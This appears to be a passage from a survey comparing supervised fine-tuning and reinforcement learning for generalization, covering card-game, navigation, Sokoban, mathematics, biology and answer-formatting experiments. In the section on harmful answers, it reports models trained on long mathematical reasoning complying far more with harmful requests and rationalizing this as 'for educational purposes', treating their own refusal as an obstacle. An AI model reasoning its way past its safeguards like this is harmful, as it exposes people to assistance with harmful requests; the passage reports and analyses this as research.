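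## Imitation compared with reinforcement learning: a card game and street navigation

Varied training tasks helped both SFT and RL in the experiments above. The choice between the two methods may matter more when the training data covers only one narrow task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared them on a card game and a navigation task, and its title became a popular slogan among AI researchers. Others have since changed the prompt wording, training length and amount of data, and the gap between the methods often shrank or disappeared.

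### A card game with a changed rule

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must write an expression that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. With an ace (worth 1), a 3, a 6 and a king, one correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1). In the out-of-distribution test, jacks, queens and kings count as 11, 12 and 13. The king is now worth 13, so the old answer fails, but 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 works.

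The prompt always includes the current rule, but the rule never changes during training, so "a king counts as 10" and "a king counts as whatever the prompt specifies" fit every training example equally well. The refund code in the email example has the same ambiguity, which affects both SFT and RL. The test is also harder because every hand has at least one face card, so the model has to calculate with card values above 10, which never appeared in training.

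### North or left?

In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along a real city route. At each point it moves forward, turns or stops. In training it gives its turns as compass directions, such as "northeast". In the test it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" instead.

Each task has a text version and a version with images, in which the model must also recognize the cards or landmarks. The versions with images allowed two more tests, which kept the rules but changed the pictures. In one, the model trained on spades and clubs, then played with hearts and diamonds. In the other, it trained on routes in New York, then followed 18 new routes in nine cities around the world.

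### What happened to the scores

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion weights, with SFT. They then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computing for each. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the text version of the card game failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the marking program couldn't read.

The table shows the out-of-distribution scores in percent.

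| What changed in the test | What the score counts | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | Hands solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | Hands solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Names of directions (text) | Correct single steps | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Names of directions (images) | Correct single steps | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Color of the cards (images) | Hands solved | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
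| City (images) | Routes completed | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. The largest drop was in text navigation, where the starting model usually handled the new directions correctly and the SFT model almost never did.

Some of these differences are more convincing than others. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, rebuilt the card game and tested it on 234 hands. If Chu and colleagues used the same number, RL gained eight hands in the text version, which could easily be luck, while SFT lost 19, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In the test on other cities, the percentages correspond to 3 of the 18 routes for the starting model, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. RL's gain there is very clear, but SFT's loss is a single route.

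RL also improved performance under the training rules. Jin and colleagues report the same out-of-distribution gains as the table, and in-distribution gains of 15.3 points for cards in text and 27.4 for cards in images. Only about a quarter of the improvement carried over to the new card values with text, and about a tenth with images. For navigation, the in-distribution gains were 15.0 points in text and 3.3 with images, so a larger share carried over. SFT generally learned the training rules too, except in the card game with images, where Chu and colleagues tried ten more settings and none improved beyond about 30%.

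The number of attempts also mattered. In the card game, a model could try each hand up to five times and received a message after each failure. RL training included these retries, whereas the SFT examples gave a correct answer on the first try. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in RL, the gain under the new card values was 0.5 points with one attempt, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. Part of RL's advantage in this game may therefore come from learning to recover from mistakes.

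### Models that ignored the rule in the prompt

Chu and colleagues also trained with SFT on examples that included mistakes and failure messages, to see whether better examples would help. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, rather than its data, caused the memorization.

Lin and colleagues disagreed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 hands with SFT. The model solved 71% of hands under the training rule and none when face cards counted as 5. When they gave it prompts with a new rule but marked its answers by the old one, it solved 68%. So it could still play the game, but it ignored a part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

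The same thing happened in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models were trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test replaced these with numbers, letters or symbols. Early in training, the models mostly used the new commands when prompted to. Later they went back to the old ones.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues varied the rule between training examples and stated it in each prompt. They used random words as commands in Sokoban and several sets of face-card values in the card game. They also tried training on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The table gives the percentage of hands solved, first by Qwen2.5-7B and then by Llama.

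| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Includes a number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT on chain of thought | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT on chain of thought, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
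| RL after brief SFT | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

Training on varied rules largely solved the problem when face cards counted as 5. But accuracy was only 6% or 7% on the test that Chu and colleagues used, where face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. A model that reads the new rule correctly still has to do unfamiliar arithmetic, and examples that show only the finished equation don't teach it how to search for one. Adding chain of thought to the examples made accuracy on this test much higher.

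In Sokoban with symbols as commands, Qwen solved only 22% of puzzles after SFT on chain of thought alone, 84% after SFT on answers with varied commands, and 100% after SFT that combined chain of thought with varied commands.

These results refute the idea that SFT always memorizes, but they don't show that RL is unnecessary. To produce the written reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL, then sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept the correct ones. The SFT models were therefore partly learning what Qwen3-8B had learned through RL. The comparison with RL was also uneven. In Sokoban, RL got Llama to only 43% even with the original commands, so SFT's higher score there meant little.

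### An early peak

Lin and colleagues reported results for the saved version of each model that did best on average across the tests, including the out-of-distribution ones. A developer who doesn't know how the inputs will change can't choose a version this way. Jin and colleagues showed how much the choice of version matters by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-7B on the card game and testing them repeatedly during training.

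Under the new card values, Llama scored highest at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen at checkpoint 120 of 800. Their scores then declined, although accuracy under the training rule kept rising. The loss on held-out hands with the training rule also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline. Jin and colleagues concluded that "SFT forgets, RL recovers." RL after the final checkpoint raised the out-of-distribution score again, but not above its earlier peak.

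They also ran RL on Qwen starting from 16 checkpoints. The table shows the percentage of hands solved before and after RL for five of them.

| SFT checkpoint | Training rule, before → after RL | New rule, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 → 20.6 | 19.7 → 16.7 |
| 400 | 32.5 → 33.3 | 15.4 → 16.7 |
| 800 | 46.6 → 47.7 | 14.1 → 19.7 |
| 1,100 | 57.3 → 63.3 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 → 73.1 | 12.8 → 9.8 |

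Most of the individual changes under the new rule are small enough to be chance, but RL raised the scores of all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 and lowered the scores of the other eight. Jin and colleagues suspect that RL needs a reasonable mixture of right and wrong answers to learn from. After too little SFT, nearly all of the model's answers are wrong, and after too much, its answers hardly vary. Chu and colleagues had also found that RL couldn't rescue a model after extreme SFT.

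RL only restored the score under the new rule. The best result after RL, 19.7%, equals what SFT alone had reached at checkpoint 100. But at that checkpoint the model solved only 20% of ordinary hands, compared with 48% after RL from checkpoint 800. Stopping SFT early would have preserved robustness, but the model would have learned much less of the game than it did with RL.

The early peak doesn't always occur, either. When Ren and colleagues trained models on long written reasoning, scores on other subjects fell at first and later rose above their starting level (see the next section).

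### Giving SFT as much data as RL

In a typical comparison, SFT trains on one correct answer per problem, while RL trains on many attempts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (ICML, 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the gap between them came from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, including science, planning and questions in other languages. This measures transfer, whereas the card game mainly measures robustness.

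RL raised the average on the twelve tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 examples in all, did clearly worse. Hou and colleagues then changed the SFT dataset in three ways:

- Keeping one correct answer only for problems that RL had managed to solve, about 10,000 examples, gave somewhat better transfer than the full set.
- Using as many correct answers to each problem as RL had found, about 39,000 examples, brought SFT close to RL.
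- Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of RL's attempts, made SFT about as good as RL.

It is surprising that imitating wrong answers should help. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct steps before the mistake.

The first change suggests that RL also benefits from ignoring some problems. In the version of RL that Hou and colleagues used, the model writes $G$ answers to each problem, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the weight

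$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If every answer to a problem is wrong, or every answer is right, all the rewards equal their mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on all of them. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that handle images to this filtering.

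The source of the answers mattered too. SFT on answers from the RL-trained version of the same model transferred better than SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and SFT on a mixture of the two transferred best. With the full 138,000 examples, SFT on the best mixture, 90% of which came from the RL-trained model, beat RL. In a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on an even mixture effectively tied with RL, scoring 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

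More answers to the same problems may help with other subjects because they include more of the rare solution methods. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in the training answers, and it identified 138, a few of them common and most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often and more successfully on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

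They also analyzed a small network in which each question has $K$ correct methods, one common in the SFT data and the others rare. After RL, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over all $K$. After SFT, it does well on new questions that need a method with a frequency of at least $1/\log K$ in the training data, but it is right at most half the time when the needed method has a frequency of $1/K$ or less. The proof assumes that pretraining has already linked each clue in a question to the right method, so it applies only to how training selects among methods the network already knows.

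Part of the measured transfer may just be learning how to present an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it probably wasn't giving answers in a form the grading program could read. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about eight of the ten points that RL added to the average. As with mT5 answering "True" to trivia questions, a model may still have the knowledge a test asks for even when it scores poorly.

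As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the best SFT data came largely from a model already trained with RL. A developer starting from scratch would still have to run RL first, or find another way to get many varied answers in the model's own style.

### Why RL stays closer to the original model

RL often preserves old abilities better than SFT even without an explicit penalty for drift. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

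$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if fine-tuning leaves every answer's probability unchanged, and it grows when fine-tuning makes the original model's usual answers unlikely. Shenfeld and colleagues average the divergence over inputs from the new task.

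Suppose a hand of cards has two correct equations. The original model writes the first 60% of the time, the second 20%, and something wrong 20%. One fine-tuned model writes the first 74% of the time, the second 25%, and something wrong 1%. Another writes the first 1% of the time, the second 98%, and something wrong 1%. Both fine-tuned models are 99% accurate, but their divergences from the original are 0.43 and 2.74, respectively.

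RL tends to produce the first kind of model because it learns from the model's own answers. The first equation appears in those answers three times as often as the second, so it gets most of the reinforcement. SFT moves the model towards whichever equation is in the dataset, even if that is the second one. Jin and colleagues give the same reason for the damage SFT does in the card game, where many hands have several solutions.

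To compare the methods fairly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. When RL and SFT models were equally good at the new task, the RL models had kept more of their old abilities. In the language tasks, RL barely changed scores on six general tests, while SFT lowered them substantially as it improved the new skill.

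They then used a much smaller network to test whether the divergence caused the forgetting. The network had learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. The divergence on the digits predicted how much the network forgot about clothing, and the same curve fit both SFT and RL ($R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

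The task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate which set of correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels forgot even less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. This is strong evidence that, at least for retention, the answers a model trains on matter more than the choice between the SFT and RL formulas. A simpler kind of RL, without penalties for wrong answers, also kept the divergence small, so those penalties aren't the main reason RL does so.

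The relationship was weaker in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, so other factors may also matter. One could be which layers training changes, which made a large difference in Yuan and colleagues' translation experiments.

*RL's Razor* is about retention, but it also helps explain the card game. The early Sokoban results and the 81% starting score in text navigation show that the models could follow a changed instruction before much fine-tuning. SFT with a fixed prompt weakened this ability, which made the models less robust. Lin and colleagues found that penalizing drift from the original model during SFT helped the models follow new instructions, but varying the prompts helped more.

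### Towers of blocks

RL doesn't guarantee generalization either. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that a model would learn more general physics by trying to build towers with RL than by copying correct moves with SFT. They based this on research suggesting that children learn about the physical world by acting on it.

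Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on 10,000 pictures of colored blocks for each of four tasks. In one, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the other three, it gave one or two numbers to move a misplaced block to a better position. On new pictures, the RL model trained to judge stability was correct 94% of the time and the SFT model 97%. The table shows average rewards on the block-moving tasks, where the maximum is 20.

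| Trained on | Tested on | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centering the top block | Centering a block beside the tower | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Judging stability | Centering the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Centering a block beside the tower | Lifting that block onto the tower | 3.7 | −5.0 |
| Lifting a block onto the tower | The same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
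| Lifting a block onto the tower | Centering a block beside the tower | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Neither method generalized reliably. A model that could center the top block perfectly failed when the misplaced block lay on the ground, although both tasks need only a sideways distance. The task in the last row should have been easy, because lifting a block onto the tower already involves centering it. The SFT model could do it, but the RL model mostly failed, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one. The RL model's average was 12.8 when counting only its readable answers.

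Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could predict a tower's stability well from the numbers inside the network, so the models contained some of the relevant information. But neither kind of training made the models use it reliably on a new task.

These experiments show that the slogan doesn't hold in general. SFT generalized well when its examples varied in the right ways, and RL on a narrow task could produce a narrow model. But if the prompt never changes and the SFT data has only one answer to each problem, prolonged SFT often damages abilities that RL would preserve, provided that RL starts from a model that gets some answers right and some wrong.

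For a company with a narrow task, varying the instructions may be a cheaper first step than RL. But somebody must guess which parts of the prompt will change, a limitation this approach shares with adding counterexamples for BERT.

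## Models trained only on mathematics

Mathematics is a popular subject for training models to reason because a program can check the answers. It is also useful for studying transfer and retention, since any change in programming ability or medical knowledge is a side effect when a model is fine-tuned only on mathematics. Two research groups tried this on the same base model and reached very different conclusions about SFT. A later study of biology models found almost the reverse of the more optimistic result.

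### Ten tests before and after

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the model trained on correct solutions, with reasoning written out, from the larger Qwen3-32B. For RL, it received a reward for right answers. The table shows percentage scores on ten of the paper's twelve tests.

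| Test | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
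| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

RL raised all ten scores. SFT raised four and lowered six, although it taught almost as much mathematics.

To compare models with different starting points, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on a group of other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

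A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the old score, so a rise from 10% to 15% is a 50% gain. On the last four tests in the table, which need little reasoning, the index was −41 for SFT and 29 for RL.

A single test with a low starting score can dominate this index. For the four tests of reasoning outside mathematics, the published scores give an index of about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, which makes the methods appear to transfer equally well. (The paper reports 69 and 80, which don't follow from its scores.) Nearly all of the index comes from the planning test, where the starting score was 10.7%. Without that test, the index is about 0 for SFT and 15 for RL.

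Huan and colleagues also computed the index for existing models that other developers had trained to reason. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models got worse at the tests that need little reasoning, while four of the five RL models improved. But seven of the nine SFT models started from chat models, which have more ability to lose because they have already learned to follow instructions. All five RL models started from base models. The difference doesn't come only from the choice of starting model, though. In one pair that shared a starting model and a set of training questions, the index on these tests was −57 for the SFT model and 39 for the RL model.

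Part of the damage came from reasoning at length on tasks that didn't need it. One test prompt asked for a resignation email to a boss. Huan and colleagues looked for tokens in each model's response that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the RL model's response and 158 in the SFT model's. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a style the SFT model had picked up from long mathematics solutions.

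The 2.3% on HaluEval is also suspiciously low. The correct answer is always "Yes" or "No", so guessing would score about 50%. As with the 1.1% on MMLU-Pro in the previous section, the grading program probably couldn't read most of the answers.

### Training for eight passes

Ren and colleagues suspected that such models looked narrow because their training had stopped too soon. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again using long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B and keeping only those with correct final answers. When they stopped after one pass through the data, the model's AIME24 score rose from 14.7% to 44.3% and its programming score only from 37.5% to 42.2%, while its instruction-following score dropped from 64.2% to 54.3%. They then ran a longer schedule of eight passes and tested the model along the way.

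| Passes through the data | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Instructions | Tokens per programming answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 765 |
| ¼ | 25.7 | 14.8 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 14,600 |
| ½ | 38.0 | 37.4 | 39.2 | 46.2 | 22,100 |
| 1 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 18,200 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 15,700 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 53.8 | 60.9 | 67.6 | 12,900 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 12,500 |

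(The tests are the ones Huan and colleagues used. The paper gives the starting science score as 44.1% in one place and 41.8% in another.)

Ren and colleagues call this pattern "dip and recovery." Scores outside mathematics were lowest a quarter of the way through the first pass through the training data. After eight passes, the model scored well above its starting point in programming and science and slightly above it in following instructions, though it had trained on none of these.

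The last column of the table suggests that the scores dipped because the model learned to write at great length before it learned to reach a conclusion. After a quarter of a pass, its average answer on MMLU-Pro was about 27,000 tokens long. The limit was 32,768, so many answers must have run out of space, and accuracy fell from 61.8% to 37.8%. On one geometry problem, the model after half a pass derived an equation it couldn't solve, noted this several times, and continued until it reached the limit. The fully trained model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

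The pattern held across three runs with different random seeds, and with solutions from a different teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Training on programming solutions instead of mathematics gave a similar curve and raised the AIME24 score to 60.3%. However, Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, recovered in programming and science but only partly in instruction-following, where its score fell from 55.2% before training to a low of 26.5%, then rose to 42.3%.

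Too little training can't fully explain why the two groups got such different results. Huan and colleagues updated the SFT model's weights about 140 times, a number Ren and colleagues reached between their first and second passes through the data. By then, Ren's model was already better at programming than the original, while Huan's had become worse. The gap on HaluEval is even larger. Huan's model scored 2.3%, while Ren's scored 76.0% after only one pass. Both groups used the same base model, teacher and learning rate, so I suspect that some of the damage Huan and colleagues reported came from how they ran or graded their tests.

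These results don't show that SFT is better than RL, either. When Ren and colleagues ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates, the model reached only 19.7% on AIME24. Huan and colleagues got 55.7% with RL from a similar starting score, so Ren and colleagues' lower score probably reflects the settings of their run. Ren and colleagues warn against ranking the methods on this evidence, since they didn't match the total amount of computation between them.

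### Poor solutions and a number game

Ren and colleagues then trained the same model on three other datasets. One kept the 20,480 problems and their final write-ups but removed the chains of thought. Another paired the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps. The third replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and used long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B.

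| Training data | MATH500 | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long chain of thought | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, write-up only | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long chain of thought | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

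SFT on the NuminaMath solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%. The model also got slightly worse at mathematics, so it hadn't traded general ability for skill at the trained task. Someone who tried only this dataset might overlook that and conclude that SFT on mathematics makes a model narrow.

Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, but their comparison can't isolate quality because the better solutions also came from a close relative of the model being trained. The work on forgetting in the previous section suggests that a model forgets less when its training answers resemble what it would have written anyway. Even flawless human solutions might therefore do more damage than solutions from a related model.

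More surprisingly, training on Countdown, a toy number game, raised the programming score from 37.5% to 43.8% and improved competition mathematics far more than training on short write-ups of real mathematics problems did. Countdown solutions contain almost no geometry or algebra, so the model must have had that knowledge already. Ren and colleagues think it learned from the game to try something, check it, and go back if it fails. Their results for another base model, InternLM2.5-20B, fit this explanation, because checking helps little when a model doesn't know enough to notice a mistake. That model is larger but started out much weaker at mathematics, and Countdown training barely changed its MATH500 score, from 53.7% to 54.5%.

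Long deliberation didn't help with everything. The model trained on short write-ups followed instructions best, and training on Countdown made instruction following slightly worse than before.

### Repetition, overtraining and size

Training repeatedly on a small dataset worked better than training once on a large one. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, using 640 updates of 32 examples each in both cases. The model trained on the repeated set scored 61.7% on AIME24 and 59.9% on science questions, versus 48.0% and 46.8% for the single pass. Repetition also did better on most of the other tests, though the single pass was slightly better on HaluEval. Eight passes through the full 20,000 examples, with larger batches, did better still, so more varied data still helped.

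The model became clearly worse only under very aggressive training settings. Sixteen passes with the usual gradual reduction in learning rate did no harm, and the final programming score was 58.0%. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, the programming score rose to 51.3% after four passes but fell to 30.9% after sixteen. The score on AIME24, a mathematics test, also fell, from 56.7% to 37.0%, so a developer would have noticed this kind of overtraining from the mathematics score alone.

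The size of the base model mattered much more. The table gives the scores of four Qwen3 models before and after eight passes over the same mathematics data.

| Weights | AIME24 | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
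| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The smallest model was still writing too much at the end of training, when its programming answers averaged about 29,000 tokens. On one number problem, it found the right candidates early, then announced dozens of times that it would check them, until it ran out of space. It had learned to write as if it were checking its work, but not how to check it. Ren and colleagues compared how well the smallest and largest models predicted the same training solutions, to find out what the largest had learned better. The gaps were among the largest for words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where a solution draws a conclusion or changes course.

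A researcher who trained only the smallest model would have found that SFT on mathematics teaches nothing useful for other tasks, which is true of that model but not of the larger ones. The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion weights, so they don't show how far the trend continues beyond that size.

### More harmful answers

The mathematics data also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave it 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judge the answers. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of them, compared with 23.3% after training on short write-ups and 53.7% after training on long chains of thought. The two datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the chains of thought must have caused most of the increase.

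The base model often refused immediately. The trained model typically began with a warning, justified answering in its chain of thought with phrases such as "for educational purposes," and then answered. A simple phrase-matching program found such justifications in 6.3% of the base model's responses and 67.3% of those from the model trained on long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them. If so, the same habit that helped with programming also weakened the model's safety behavior. The phrase counts are consistent with this explanation but don't establish what happened inside the network.

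### An early peak in biology

Longer training had a different effect on models built for biology. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 of them. Each combined a small language model with a second network already trained on DNA, gene activity or proteins. For each of three tasks, the researchers held back a part of biology to use as an out-of-distribution test:

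- Explaining how a genetic variant leads to a disease, tested on networks of interacting genes that were absent from training.
- Picking the best drug target from five genes, tested on a type of liver cancer after training on four other diseases.
- Predicting what a protein does, tested on two species that the model hadn't trained on.

The number of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) passes ranged from 1 to 32. On the DNA task, the model with 1.7 billion weights rose from about 68% to 90% accuracy on familiar gene networks by the sixteenth pass. On new networks, its accuracy peaked at around 73% after two to four passes and fell back to about 68% after 32. The other tasks followed the same pattern, and on the drug-target task the fall from the peak reached roughly 18 percentage points.

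RL after a short period of SFT improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar biology. With eight passes in total on the DNA task, the best accuracy on new networks was around 78%, after one to three passes of SFT and RL for the rest. Using SFT for all eight gave about 71% with the same small model. (A pass of RL takes more computing than a pass of SFT, so this comparison favors RL.)

Fesser and colleagues also found that more data helped more reliably than more passes. When they increased the protein task's dataset from 4,000 to 20,000 examples and trained for a single pass, the small model's score on new species rose from 0.11 to 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and leveled off without falling.

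The experiments behind this result and the apparently opposite finding, that repetition beats fresh data, tested different things. A pass through 20,000 examples is also five times as much training as a pass through 4,000, so part of the gain may have come from training for longer. Ren and colleagues held the amount of training fixed. They also found that more examples helped when the number of passes stayed the same, so the studies agree on the value of more data but differ on what happens when training continues on the same examples.

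### Why did one improve and the other decline?

The Qwen models in the biology study had at most 4 billion weights, which would explain weak transfer but not why it peaked early and then fell. The mathematics model with 4 billion weights was still improving in programming and science at the end of its eight passes. In the card game described earlier, accuracy under a new rule also peaked early and then declined in models with 7 and 11 billion weights. Fesser and colleagues also tried a newer model from Google, which raised some scores but did not remove the trade-off. Size could still play a part, however, because nobody in these studies trained a 14-billion-weight model on the biology tasks.

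The training data differed too. The whole DNA dataset has 1,449 examples, with explanations that average about 300 words, whereas a mathematics solution could be up to 16,384 tokens long. A model can probably memorize a short explanation in a few passes. The biology explanations also describe a known mechanism from start to finish, so they give less practice at searching for an answer and recovering from mistakes. But the protein task had 20,000 examples and still showed the early peak, so a small dataset can't be the whole reason.

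I think the most important difference is that the two groups meant different things by "out of distribution". Ren and colleagues tested transfer. Their fine-tuning didn't cover programming or science, but the base model had learned a lot about both in pretraining, and better habits of reasoning could help it use that knowledge. Fesser and colleagues tested robustness by keeping the task the same and changing the biology. They point out that an unfamiliar gene network or species may work through different mechanisms, while new problems in mathematics and programming often share the structure of the old ones. What a model learns about familiar diseases, such as which genes usually matter, can then mislead it about a new one. They graded only the final answers, so they can't tell how often their models relied on such shortcuts.

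On this reading, a single model could show both patterns. Long training on mathematics might improve its programming while making it worse at mathematics problems with an unusual rule, as happened in the card game. Ren and colleagues didn't test for this, but they have published their intermediate models, so others could. Until then, a developer can't rely on in-distribution accuracy to decide when to stop, because it rose with continued training whether the model was becoming more or less general.

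## When a narrow lesson spreads to other subjects, and when it does not

Training on mathematics changed how well models programmed and how readily they answered harmful requests, although the training data contained no programming or harmful requests. A lesson in one subject can therefore spread to others, sometimes where the effect is unwanted. Fairly small changes to the training examples can determine whether this happens.

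### Boxed answers

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested this with a simple habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 arithmetic and algebra word problems, each with a short worked solution that ended in a boxed answer, then asked the model for gift ideas, facts and technical help. All 150 examples fit two rules, "box the answers to mathematics problems" and "box every answer". They wanted the model to learn the second, as a stand-in for habits that a company might want in every conversation, such as always giving the company's name.

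In some versions, every training answer began with the same extra sentence. The table shows how often the model then boxed its answers to questions outside mathematics.

| Sentence at the start of each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with the box itself left out of the loss | 97.4% |
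| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other unrelated sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

Trained on the examples alone, the model mostly learned the narrow rule. Adding one sentence that stated the policy made the habit almost universal. De la Fuente and Conmy think this happens because the model, once it has written the sentence, tends to continue consistently with it. Training on the box itself was unnecessary, since leaving it out of the loss did no harm.

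The researchers can't explain why one unrelated sentence raised the rate to 62.5%. They suggest it may lead the model to treat a request for gift ideas as another problem with a formatted answer. But all the unrelated sentences helped somewhat, so a fixed opening may help regardless of its content, by making a new answer resemble the training answers.

A habit can also spread to some subjects but not others. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a similar model on everyday questions about food, pests and pets, with answers that gave weight to animal suffering. On new questions, the model showed more concern for animals than one trained on the same recommendations supported only by practical reasons. But when they asked it for help with a programming project, it gave an ordinary technical answer.

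### Answers written by another model

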